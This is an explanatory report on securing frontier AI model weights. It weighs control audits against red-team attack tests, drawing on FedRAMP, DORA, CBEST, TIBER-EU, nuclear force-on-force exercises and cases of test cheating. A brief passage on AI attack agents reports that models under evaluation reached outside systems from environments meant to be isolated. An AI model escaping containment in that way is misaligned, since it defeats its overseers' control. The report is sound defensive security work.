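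Two of the mandatory rules would suit AI developers well. A provider must treat an out-of-date description of a control as a vulnerability and correct it. It must also treat failures in its detection process as vulnerabilities, so a drift checker that crashed and that nobody restarted would itself be a finding.

FedRAMP also recommends deadlines for reducing the danger from a flaw after a provider has evaluated it. For the most serious flaws in Class D, the deadline is 12 hours if attackers can probably exploit the flaw and reach it from the internet, and eight days if they probably can't exploit it. For some less serious flaws in Class C, the deadline is 128 days. Repair time adds to the exposure in the formula, so a developer that takes a month to fix a flaw gains almost nothing by looking for it every hour instead of every day.

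Letting providers decide how often to run attack tests allows them to save money by testing rarely. Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* recommends testing at least yearly and again after significant changes, such as adding an internet-accessible service. Elevate advises companies on FedRAMP and would gain from more testing, but the recommendation makes sense because changes tend to introduce new flaws. A developer that relies on FedRAMP for part of SL4 should now also disclose how often it chooses to test.

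### The three-year cycle in EU finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires all but the smallest financial firms to test, at least once a year, all computer systems that support critical or important functions. Firms that regulators select must also undergo a threat-led test on live systems at least every three years, although the regulator can require these tests more or less often. FMA's *DORA*, a guide by Austria's financial regulator, adds that firms should test after larger changes, incidents or upgrades.

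Three years is a long time to wait for a test meant to find dangerous flaws. Even if the threat-led test had a 90 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the flaw would last 22 months on average. The yearly tests shorten that time for flaws they can detect. The threat-led test makes more sense as a periodic measure of how well the whole firm withstands an attack, and the European Commission restricts it to firms for which its complexity and risks are justified.

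A three-year cycle would probably be too slow for an AI developer. In that time, it may replace its most valuable model several times and move much of its work to computing sites that didn't exist during the last exercise. A yearly exercise, with an extra one after a major redesign, seems a more reasonable minimum. Testing much more often than that might lead developers to hire weaker testers, because few teams can imitate a capable state attacker.

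DORA also requires some financial firms to assess vulnerabilities before they deploy new or existing software and infrastructure for important functions. The rule applies to central securities depositories, which keep records of who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers. An AI developer could likewise test each new cluster before copying any weights to it. Otherwise, the cluster could go untested until the next scheduled test, during the period when mistakes are most likely.

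### Attack testing by AI agents

Most of the cost of an attack test is skilled labor, so developers have had to choose between frequent, shallow tests and rare, deep ones. AI agents could ease this trade-off. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps on its own, such as scanning a network, trying a stolen password and deciding what to attack next. A developer can run many copies at once and repeat the attack after every important change.

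The agent doesn't have to be as good as a human team to be useful. A yearly exercise with a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw leaves it undetected for 18 months on average. An agent that attacks every month needs only a 5.4 percent chance each time to match that average. But this again assumes independent attempts. Twelve runs of the same model may fail for the same reason, in which case the developer has paid for 12 tests and learned no more than one would have shown. Switching to a newer or different model would improve the chance of finding what earlier runs missed.

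The speed of Anthropic's automated attacks on its own misuse filters gives some idea of the possible savings, but filters suit automated testing unusually well. An agent can try thousands of prompts and learn immediately whether each one worked, whereas a few clumsy attempts on a guarded network could expose the attacker. MITRE also sees efficiency gains from tools that automate the imitation of real attackers, but its recommendation to FedRAMP doesn't measure those gains at an AI developer.

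Many measurements of agents' hacking skills come from ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. Ranges are safe and repeatable, so they are good for comparing agents. They are less useful for estimating how often an agent would find a flaw in a particular developer's network. A range may have no security staff who respond to alarms, no ordinary traffic that an attack might disrupt, and no help desk to deceive. Its designers have also usually made sure that it has at least one route to the target, which a real network may not have.

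Some of these differences can make ranges harder to attack than real companies, which accumulate forgotten accounts and abandoned programs that a tidy practice network may lack. A developer could get a more relevant estimate by planting 20 harmless flaws in a copy of its own infrastructure. If the agent finds three, its chance of finding a flaw of that kind is roughly 15 percent. The estimate wouldn't cover flaws that the developer's engineers didn't think to plant.

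Attack agents also need containment. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI models under evaluation had reached outside systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. A developer should therefore check that the agent's environment is isolated before every run, using ordinary software that can't carry out an attack. It should also enforce a list of permitted targets at the network level, because an instruction to stay within bounds won't reliably restrain an agent designed to get past barriers.

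### The costs of constant testing

Frequent tests can exhaust the people who respond to alarms. If automated attacks set off 40 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to investigate, they use up ten hours of staff time daily. Staff who find that almost every alert is a test will start closing alerts without looking, and may then dismiss a real theft. Setting the monitoring software to ignore the testers' machines would solve the workload problem, but a thief could then use those machines without being detected. It is better to have software check most of the test alerts and to pass only a small, unpredictable sample to people.

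Tests can also damage live systems. The European Commission lists crashes, interrupted services and the loss, alteration or disclosure of data among the dangers of threat-led tests. Small risks add up when tests run often. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, running the test daily gives about a 31 percent chance of at least one outage in a year. For an AI developer, an outage might stop customers from using a model or interrupt an expensive training run. Engineers can try new checks on a copy of the system first, and keep the riskiest attacks for planned exercises with someone ready to stop them.

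Permanent testers need access all year, which makes them attractive targets. An outside team that attacks for 12 weeks every three years needs working credentials for about 8 percent of the time, while a standing team or automated attacker may hold them constantly. A thief who took over the testing tools would have a map of the network and a set of attack programs, and could pass off suspicious behaviour as testing. Credentials should therefore expire after each run, and none should allow anyone to read the real weights. FedRAMP also advises providers not to weaken their systems' security to make scanning or assessment easier, which rules out shortcuts such as a permanent firewall exception for the testers.

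Over time, defenders learn the testers' habits. They may recognise the names of the testers' tools, recognise the testers' machines or notice that attacks always begin on a Monday. Detection rates then rise even if the company is no better at detecting unfamiliar attackers. Keeping each test secret, as the European Commission wants for threat-led tests, doesn't prevent this. An internal team can reduce the problem by changing its tools and imitating different attackers, but an outside team that the defenders have never met provides a fairer test.

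Unpredictable timing also helps, but it lets flaws last longer on average. If tests come at completely random times with the same average interval, a flaw lasts *T*/*d* on average instead of *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), because some gaps between tests are very long. For the weekly check, the average rises only from 9.5 to 10 weeks, so there is little reason to keep a fixed schedule. For the yearly exercise, it rises from 18 months to two years. A developer could avoid most of that increase by holding the exercise every year but varying the start date by a month or two.

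## How much weight should each kind of evidence carry?

A successful attack should outweigh any audit, but a failed attack is usually much weaker evidence than it seems. Its weight depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if a way in existed, and they are unlikely to succeed when they are much less capable than the attacker they stand in for. So no fixed weighting of audits and tests can be right for every claim.

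### What a failed attack proves

Suppose each attempt to steal the model weights has a chance *p* of success. The probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often ask how large *p* could be before such a run of failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The answer is the 95 percent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent failed attempts | Upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
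|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |

One failed attack therefore rules out little more than near-certain success. Surgeons face the same problem when a new technique has harmed none of their first ten patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they use the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound on the risk at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts without harm. The rule is rough for ten attempts, where it gives 30 percent instead of 26, but accurate for 100.

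RAND rates the feasibility of each route to the weights on a five-point scale, and the lowest score covers any chance of success up to 20 percent. To show by testing alone that a route deserved even this lenient score, a developer would need 14 independent attacks on it, all of which failed.

The formula also requires independent attempts with a constant chance of success, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Real attempts rarely meet either condition, because a returning team tends to miss the same flaws, and the developer's systems and defenders change between exercises.

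A bigger difficulty is that the bound applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. Fuzzing, for example, tests a program by automatically feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (2018) addresses how likely a fuzzer is to find a vulnerability after finding none. If a million independent inputs have produced no fault, the rule of three puts the chance of a fault on the next input at no more than three in a million. But a skilled thief doesn't choose inputs the way a fuzzer does, so the thief's chance could be far higher. Likewise, ten failed attempts by commercial testers are weak evidence that an eleventh attempt, by an intelligence agency, would fail.

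### Adding a clean test to an audit

The upper bound leaves out everything else a developer knows, including its audit results. Bayesian reasoning can include this information, because it starts with a prior probability and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The prior matters most when there is little data. For example, after ten failed attempts, two standard "neutral" priors put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at about 8 percent and about 5 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior that uses all the available information.

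Suppose a serious flaw is as likely to exist as not. If it exists, a test has a probability *d* of finding it. A test that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 70 percent, the odds fall from 1 to 0.3, which is a probability of 23 percent. If *d* is 10 percent, they fall only to 0.9, which is a probability of 47 percent. The table adds two other starting points. All these inputs are illustrative.

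| Chance of a serious flaw before the test | After a clean test with a 70% chance of finding it | After a clean test with a 10% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 78% |
| 50% | 23% | 47% |
| 20% | 7% | 18% |

An audit informs the starting probability of a serious flaw, in the first column. A developer that lacks a third of the required controls might start at 80 percent, and one that has them all might start at 50. On these numbers, a good red-team result doesn't make up for a poor audit, because the first developer would still have a 55 percent chance of a serious flaw after a strong test found nothing, compared with 47 percent for the second after a weak test found nothing.

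The chance that an attacker has a usable way in may start much higher for the most capable attackers. RAND expects them to know of several unreported software flaws at a time. If that chance is 99 percent, a clean result from the stronger test lowers it only to 97 percent.

The value of *d* is usually unknown, which limits what a developer can learn by hiring the same team repeatedly. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a flaw exists, and a team is equally likely to be strong, with a 70 percent chance of finding the flaw in each test, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. After one clean test, the chance of a flaw is 38 percent. After ten clean tests by the same team, it is 15 percent, because repeatedly finding nothing also suggests that the team is weak. After ten clean tests by ten separately chosen teams, it is less than 1 percent. Real teams share training and tools, so changing testers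 helps less than this example suggests, but it is still worthwhile.

### The capability gap

Hired testers can hardly use bribery, extortion or planted employees, which are among the strongest methods that states have. RAND estimates that bribery and extortion have a 60 to 80 percent chance of success for OC3 and OC4 operations against an average technology company, and more than 80 percent for OC5. For placing a candidate in a job at the company, the estimate is at most 20 percent at OC3, 40 to 60 percent at OC4 and more than 80 percent at OC5. These estimates assume only SL1 defences, so a well-protected developer should do better.

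Testers can't legally extort a developer's staff, even if the developer commissions the test. A developer can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on its chip supplier's, unless the supplier agrees. The developer can let a tester apply for a job with an invented history, but a real spy might work honestly for three years before stealing anything. Commercial testers sometimes discover new software flaws, but they rarely keep a stock of secret ones. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have what RAND calls "legal cover", and can intercept communications.

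A developer can make up for part of this gap by giving the testers access that they couldn't obtain themselves:

| Attacker's advantage | What the developer can provide | What the test still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A bribed or coerced employee | Employee credentials and a volunteer who cooperates | Whether real staff would give in, and whether colleagues would notice |
| A planted employee | A job-holder's access and knowledge of internal systems | Whether hiring checks would catch the agent |
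| A compromised supplier | Control of a device or software update inside a test network | How hard the supplier is to compromise |
| A secret software flaw | Permission to treat one product as already defeated | Flaws in products that nobody thought to include |
| Years of study | Designs, source code and time with the engineers | Insights that the testers lack the skill to reach |

When testers start with an employee's access, the test shows what an attacker could do after recruiting an employee, but not how likely the recruitment is. The estimated chance of theft by this route is the chance of recruiting an employee multiplied by the chance of reaching the weights with that employee's help. If the help gives an attacker a 10 percent chance of reaching the weights, a state with an 85 percent chance of recruiting help has an 8.5 percent chance overall, and an opportunistic hacker with a 5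 percent chance of recruiting help has a 0.5 percent chance.

If testers manage a theft starting with employee credentials, a developer that expects attacks from leading states should treat it as almost as serious as one that starts from the public internet. The same result is less alarming for a developer worried only about opportunistic hackers.

Giving testers more access doesn't teach them the attacks that states know, though. RAND cites attacks that states invented years or decades before anyone else discovered them. A tester who has never heard of a way to leak data through a computer's electrical emissions won't try it, even when working beside the server that stores the weights. For OC5, this gap in knowledge may matter more than the gap in access, and hiring a commercial team can't close it.

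### Four ways to combine the evidence

An audit and an attack test can disagree. The table takes two such cases and applies four possible rules for combining the results.

| Rule | Every control is in place, but a red team reaches the weights | A third of the controls are missing, but a red team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, half from each | 50 out of 100 | 83 out of 100 |
| Baseline as entry condition, tests decide | Fail | Fail at the audit, so the test would not yet take place |
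| Successful attack overrides the audit | Fail | The audit result stands |
| Assurance case | The claims that the attack disproved fail | Depends on what the missing controls were for |

A single score ranks the companies wrongly here, though it is easy to publish and compare. It puts the second company well above the first, even though the second lacks many defences and the red team's failure is weak evidence. Changing the weights would not solve the problem, because in any average a good result can offset a bad one.

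RAND's view that investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps" in another applies to evidence as well as defences. If a thief's chance of robbing a company is 2 percent through software, 2 percent through suppliers and 50 percent through the front door, the average is 18 percent. A company where every route offers 18 percent has the same average, but the first company is much easier to rob because a thief who knows the routes will choose the front door. If a regulator insists on a single number, the result for the weakest route is more informative than the average.

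Scores can also count the same evidence twice. NIST's catalogue lists penetration testing as a control, so one exercise could earn points in both the audit half and the testing half of the score. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the pieces depend on each other or share causes of failure. An auditor and a red team that both relied on the developer's own list of servers would share a cause of failure. If the list omitted a cluster holding an unprotected copy of the model's weights, both could still report good results.

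If a developer must meet the control baseline before adversarial testing begins, it can't offset missing controls with a lucky test result, and testers don't spend their time on faults that an auditor could easily find. This order also fits RAND's advice that organisations should generally have mature versions of one security level's controls before investing in the next.

The entry condition has to allow substitutes. RAND distinguishes between a company that consistently falls short of a benchmark and one that achieves similar goals in a slightly different way. A strict checklist would exclude both. The larger weakness is that a clean test result is enough to pass, however weak the testers were. A developer could hire a cheap team for two weeks and pass. The rule's value therefore depends on the minimum standard it sets for the test.

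### When a successful attack should override an audit

Successful attacks should take priority because, as Herley (2016) puts it in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". If testers copy stand-in weights out of a cluster, no number of completed checklists can show that the cluster was secure that day.

However, the override needs limits. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor criticizes the popular slogan that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect. He argues that if a single vulnerability made a system insecure, no large system could be secure, because all of them have some. If developers failed the assessment whenever a red team found any flaw, every developer would fail, and outsiders could not use the results to judge which was safer.

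The weight of a successful attack depends on which claim it disproved. If testers take over an employee's laptop but can't reach the weights, they have disproved the claim that laptops are secure, but not the claim that the weights are. If testers reach the weights only with help that no OC3 attacker could obtain, the developer's SL3 claim may still hold, though an SL4 claim would not. RAND's independent layers are an exception because the failure of one layer counts as a failure of the whole system.

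The override should also end once the developer has repaired the flaw and other testers have tried the route again. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. After a theft through a forgotten backup, for example, the developer might replace its claim about the whole company with a narrower one about the clusters it has since searched for other backups.

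A permanent override would also penalize developers for testing honestly. If one bad result ruined a developer's rating for years, developers would sensibly hire the weakest acceptable testing team. Setting a minimum standard for testers and giving developers credit for flaws they found and fixed both reduce this temptation.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system will do what its owner claims. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a definition of it as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", for a defined application in a defined environment. In a security assurance case, the claims are about security. According to *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), the writer starts with a general claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence such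 as test results, monitoring reports or code reviews can support each one.

Take the claim that an OC3 attacker can't get more than 1 GB of weights out of a particular cluster before staff stop the theft. A developer might support it like this:

| Smaller claim | Audit evidence | Test evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is behind the output cap | A register of copies, checked against a search of all storage | A simulated insider looks for stray copies | Engineers have added storage since the search |
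| The cap holds at its stated rate | Settings on the network equipment | Testers send stand-in data past the limit | They tried only one connection at a time |
| Nobody can raise the cap alone | Permissions and approval records | A volunteer asks for an improper change | One administrator controls both approvers' accounts |
| Staff stop a theft before 1 GB has left | Alarm settings and staff rotas | Time from the first transfer to the block | The security team had heard about the exercise |
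| Nobody can carry the weights out on a disk | Entry logs and guard posts | Testers carry an inert device past the checkpoint | They tried only during the day |

The relative weight of audits and tests should depend on the claim. An audit is better evidence that the register is complete, because testers see only the places they visit. Tests are better evidence of response time, because a rota shows who should be on duty but not how fast they react. With a single score, the developer would have to weight audits and tests in the same ratio for all five claims.

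*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls doubts like those in the last column "defeaters". The stronger the doubt, the less the evidence counts. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has to take a dangerous AI system offline within seven days. Each step may be fast enough by itself, but an evaluator might suspect delays between the steps. Similar delays could allow weight theft. Even if an alarm goes off within an hour and an engineer can block a transfer in ten minutes, the weights may leave overnight before anyone assigns the alert.

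Writing out the claims also shows how easily the overall conclusion could be wrong. If the five claims are independent and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77 percent, which is probably lower than a reader would guess from five reassuring test reports alone.

Developers also depend on other companies' defences. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how a manufacturer can build its assurance case on its suppliers' cases, with explicit assumptions linking them. A developer that rents a data centre could rely on the owner's case for the guards and locks. If one of the linking assumptions was that the owner checks visitors' bags, readers would see that the developer's claim fails if those checks stop.

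Some published frameworks mention tests without making a case of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed one developer's promise of "advanced security red teaming" and scored it 10 percent as proof that the developer's containment measures would be sufficient. The reviewers saw red-teaming as a way to gather evidence, not as proof, and wanted the developer to explain in advance why its measures should work.

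One weakness of an assurance case is that the developer normally writes it and can choose claims that are easy to support. A long case also takes skill to review, and two companies' cases may be hard to compare because they make different claims. A regulator could reduce these problems by specifying the top claim and the attacker to defend against, and leaving the developer to supply the argument. The other rules, except the single score, are also useful within an assurance case. The baseline can supply the minimum evidence, and a successful attack can overturn any claim it contradicts.

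### From SL2 to SL5

At every level, a successful attack within the rules of the test is decisive evidence that security is inadequate. A failed attack becomes weaker evidence of adequate security from SL2 to SL5, mainly because realistic attempts become too expensive to repeat.

RAND's outcomes for SL2, SL4 and SL5 concern stopping "most" operations of the relevant grade. If "most" means more than half, a developer would need five independent failed attacks to bring the upper bound on the attack success rate below 50 percent. The second column of the table gives the cost of five attempts at the top of RAND's budget for each attacker. The other columns reflect a judgement about how to weigh the evidence.

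| Level | Cost of five full-scale attempts | Value of a failed attack | Evidence that should count most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | $50,000 | High, if the testers match OC2 | A broad audit and repeated penetration tests |
| SL3 | $5 million | Moderate, if testers have code and employee access | Red-team and insider exercises, after a full audit |
| SL4 | $50 million | Low for the whole system, moderate for a single layer | Attacks on each layer from the inside, and hardware limits |
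| SL5 | $5 billion | Very low | Physical limits, formal proofs and inspection of what was built |

At SL2, a developer can afford both a control audit and adversarial testing. RAND considers "blind spots" the greatest concern at this level, and a broad audit is good at finding them. A commercial red team can also match or exceed an OC2 attacker's abilities, so if it fails to break in, that is some evidence that an OC2 attacker would fail too.

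Tests should probably carry more weight at SL3 than at any other level. A well-funded team with source code and an employee's login can imitate many OC3 attackers reasonably well, and insiders can exploit weaknesses that a document review would miss. But some companies would not want to pay for five full-scale exercises, so most SL3 claims will rest on one or two exercises and a good explanation of why the results apply more widely.

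From SL4 upwards, testing parts of the system under harsh assumptions makes more sense than simulating a whole operation. If testers control a computer inside the protected environment and still can't exceed a hardware limit on outgoing data, that result doesn't depend on how the attacker got in, so it is useful even against a state with secret methods of entry. Developers also know less about such attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence, which makes it hard for developers to judge how realistic their own tests are.

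At SL5, assurance has to rest mainly on an argument from design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal methods and expert judgement among its types of evidence, alongside experiments and operational data. A mathematical proof that a chip can't output the weights covers attacks that no tester has thought of, if the chip matches the design and the proof's assumptions hold. Auditors therefore become more important again, but they need to inspect chips, cables and buildings rather than policies. Red teams should keep looking for counterexamples, since even one would show that the argument from design is wrong.

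### Are attack tests too arbitrary?

The result of a red-team exercise depends on who took part, how long they had and whether they were lucky. Two companies with the same flaw could each hire a team with a 50 percent chance of finding it. Half the time, only one team would find the flaw, and a regulator that fined only that team's client for failing would be punishing it for bad luck.

This is a good argument against ranking companies by test results, but a much weaker one against acting on them. A flaw that testers find by luck is still real, and the company's engineers can repeat the attack to confirm that it works. That makes a successful attack less arbitrary than many audit findings, which can depend on how an auditor interprets a phrase such as "appropriate monitoring".

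Arbitrariness does the most harm when a test finds no problems, and better specifications would help. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming second among possible priorities for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important. Irregular's commercial interest is a reason for some caution, but independent reviewers examined whether the paper's method favoured such interests. A specification could require planted flaws for human testers as well as for AI agents. If a team found only one of ten planted flaws, its failure to reach the model weights would be weak evidence that they were secure.

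### Do baselines reward paperwork?

A company can satisfy a poor baseline by writing policies that nobody follows. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the field's most urgent challenges is to keep frontier AI audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise". RAND cautions that a very prescriptive framework may distract an organisation from its particular needs, while a very flexible one may leave it insecure even if it follows the instructions.

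Herley's argument suggests that lists of controls will also tend to grow. One break-in can show that a list is insufficient, so somebody adds a control. But nobody can show that an existing control is unnecessary, because they would have to observe a secure system without it, and no observation can establish that a system is secure. Useless controls therefore accumulate, and staff spend time on them that they could have spent on better ones.

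If nobody can name a claim in the assurance case that a control supports, the control probably doesn't belong in the baseline. A red team can then switch it off in a test copy of the system and see whether attacks become easier. If they don't, this is only weak evidence that the control is useless, but acting on it is better than keeping every control forever.

It also helps to have software enforce rules instead of relying on people to follow them. At SL3, RAND recommends that code enforce security policies wherever feasible, for example by disabling USB ports for unapproved devices. To show the danger of relying on people, it cites the millions of emails meant for the US military's .mil addresses that went to Mali's .ml addresses instead. A written reminder to check the address would satisfy an auditor who looked only for a policy, but auditors can inspect a filter that blocks the wrong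 address, and testers can try to get past it.

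## Who should run the tests and judge the results?

A security test involves five jobs: choosing the adversary to imitate, attacking, refereeing, deciding whether the result is good enough, and making sure someone fixes the flaws. The developer has to help with each, since it owns the systems and knows them best. But outsiders have little reason to trust a good result if the developer has the final say in all five. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants divide the jobs between several organisations, and their experience can help show which divisions work.

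### When the developer does everything

Suppose a developer tests whether thieves could reach its model weights. It expects attacks by states but chooses to imitate a criminal gang because that test is cheaper. It hires a red team that hopes for another contract next year. When the testers find a forgotten copy of the weights on a research server, the head of security rules that the server was out of scope. The executives decide that the other findings are tolerable and postpone repairs until after the next product launch. Without anyone telling an outright lie, the developer can then announce that a red team failed to steal its weights.

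The developer can also choose which tests to mention. If a serious flaw exists and each of three red teams has an independent 50 percent chance of finding it, all three find it only 12.5 percent of the time. A developer that quietly hired all three would have an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. An outside referee can prevent this by registering each test before it starts and recording the result, whatever it is. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results.

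### Threat-led testing in finance

The UK's CBEST programme and the TIBER-EU framework from the European Central Bank (ECB) set out how to run threat-led tests on financial firms. European authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes threat-led tests compulsory for some firms. The ECB has adopted TIBER-EU for the DORA tests of the significant banks it supervises, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

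According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, a CBEST test begins with the regulator identifying the important services to test, such as payments. The bank being tested proposes the computer systems behind each service, and the two agree on what the testers should try to achieve, such as altering payment data. The bank therefore can't leave out its weakest service, though it might still omit a system that the regulator doesn't know about.

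Next, an outside intelligence company works out who might attack the bank and how. It looks for things a real attacker could discover, such as an exposed server, and writes scenarios based on real attacks. It should always consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers. The work takes about ten weeks, and the regulator comments on the draft reports. Using a separate company makes sense because testers who chose their own adversary might pick one whose methods they already knew.

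A red team then attacks the live systems for several months and reports its progress about once a week. If the testers get stuck, they can ask for a "leg-up", such as a working login. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the bank and the authority must both approve each leg-up, and the bank lists the leg-ups in its summary of the test so that readers can tell how far the team got without help.

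Banks normally use an outside red team. TIBER-EU lets a bank's own staff carry out the attack only in exceptional circumstances and with prior approval, and DORA bars significant banks from using internal testers at all. The ECB warns that internal testers know what the bank can detect, which makes their attack less realistic. It recommends that at least one experienced outsider join them. Many AI developers have internal red teams, and a similar rule would stop them from relying on those teams alone.

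A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise, keeps it secret from the defenders, and can halt the attack if a live service is in danger. The bank also hires and pays the intelligence company and the red team, so it still has influence over the people testing it.

The supervising authority limits this influence. Under TIBER-EU, the authority's test manager can invalidate the test if somebody compromises its secrecy or there are strong signs of foul play. The bank may still finish the test for its own benefit, but it receives no attestation. In CBEST, the testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff, manipulated the reports or pressed for a good result. Companies are usually reluctant to report a paying client, but CBEST testers must belong to CREST, a professional body with an enforceable code of conduct,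 so staying silent could lose them more than one contract.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what has happened. Under TIBER-EU, the red team has four weeks to write its report. The defenders then write their own, matching what they noticed to what the red team did. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both teams replay it step by step and discuss what the red team could have achieved with more time. At an AI developer, a replay might show that an alarm went off when stand-in data left the weight server, but the person on duty mistook the transfer for a routine backup.

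The bank then writes a repair plan that lists each weakness, its root cause, who will fix it and the risk of not fixing it. In CBEST, the regulator reviews the plan and tracks the repairs, which can take six to 12 months or longer. Under TIBER-EU, the authority approves the plan and then signs an attestation. In the template from the ECB's attestation guide, *TIBER-EU* (2025), the authority confirms that the bank took part and that the test met the framework's requirements.

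Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU gives a pass or a fail. Testers could take over a bank's payment system in the first week, and the bank could still earn an attestation if it ran the test properly and planned the repairs. Without a pass mark, a bank has less reason to steer testers away from its weak points. The ECB also strongly encourages authorities to choose test managers who aren't involved in supervising the bank being tested. But a regulator of AI developers would sometimes need a yes or no, for example on whether a developer may keep a dangerous model on a particular cluster. It could run the test in the same way and make that decision separately, after seeing the audit, the test results and the repairs.

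### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

US nuclear regulators judge whether a plant's defence succeeded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants, requires protection such as barriers, alarms and armed guards. It also defines a "design basis threat", a partly secret description of the attackers that plants must be able to stop. At least once every three years, each plant undergoes a force-on-force exercise, in which mock attackers with laser weapons try to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor.

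This is probably the closest precedent for pairing a control baseline with adversarial testing at a given RAND security level. The regulator chooses the attacker and judges the outcome, and federal law requires it to ensure that plants correct serious defects. Because plants know the dates in advance, partly so that nobody mistakes the mock attackers for real ones, the exercises don't test how guards react to a complete surprise.

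The choice of attackers caused a conflict of interest in security exercises at US nuclear plants. In 2004 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock adversary force. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the commercial plants, so in many exercises its employees would attack their own colleagues. If the attackers won convincingly, Wackenhut could lose a guard contract. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) designed the scenarios and judged the results, which reduced the problem, but a referee would struggle to prove that an attacker had held back. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence these exercises. A similar conflict would arise if the company that monitors an AI developer's network also supplied its red team.

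Wackenhut also guarded Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee that is outside the NRC's programme because it belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE). In June 2003 the site held a test to get realistic data for its security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The inspectors found that two members of the guard force had improperly seen information about the test shortly beforehand.

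They also heard that this had gone on for years. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New*, an article by a US watchdog group, quotes examples from the inspectors' report. Before some earlier tests, guards had learned which building and wall the attackers would choose, what their target was, and whether they would create a diversion. The guards redeployed to produce what the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, called "impressive but faked results". A faked success can be worse than no test, because the site may base its security plan on the result and conclude that it needs fewer guards.

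After three peace activists broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in July 2012, the US Department of Energy (DOE) sent inspectors, who planned a written test of the guards' knowledge. The day before the test, an inspector found a copy of the questions and answers in a patrol car, and DOE had to rewrite the test. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* confirmed that numerous captains, lieutenants and guards had received the questions and answers in advance.

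The guard company, by then called WSI, denied that its employees had meant to do anything wrong. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that the inspector general did not believe a claim that staff had been too inattentive to realize what they had. The company later lost its contract to guard the site.

The 2012 leak began when a federal security official at Y-12 said he wasn't qualified to review the draft test, so it went to the guard company instead, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its staff couldn't judge a red team's plan and asked the developer's security engineers to check it. That would warn the people the test was supposed to surprise.

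A referee can also look for leaks, for example by giving each member of the control team a slightly different start date for the attack. If the defenders cancelled leave for one of those dates, the referee would know that someone had leaked it, and probably who.

The table shows how the finance and nuclear programmes divide the five jobs.

| Job | CBEST | TIBER-EU | NRC exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
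| Choose the adversary | An intelligence company that the firm hires; the regulator reviews its work | An outside intelligence company; the test manager approves the scenarios | The NRC |
| Attack | An accredited company that the firm hires | Usually an outside red team that the firm hires | A mock adversary force that the industry supplies |
| Referee | The regulator oversees; the firm manages the exercise | The authority's test manager | The NRC |
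| Decide whether the result is good enough | The regulator, without a pass mark | The firm's supervisors, separately from the test | The NRC |
| Enforce repair | The regulator | The authority approves the plan; supervisors can follow it up | The NRC |

In all three programmes, the tested organisation or its industry pays the attackers, but a public authority can overrule it on the choice of adversary and how the test is run. When developers run their own tests, nobody can overrule them on these decisions.

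### Levels of audit assurance

Outsiders also need to know how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The costs below are their estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Auditors | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
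| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Accredited organisations, with specialists where needed | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several accredited auditors, with money from a source other than the developer | Deception by several parties together; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
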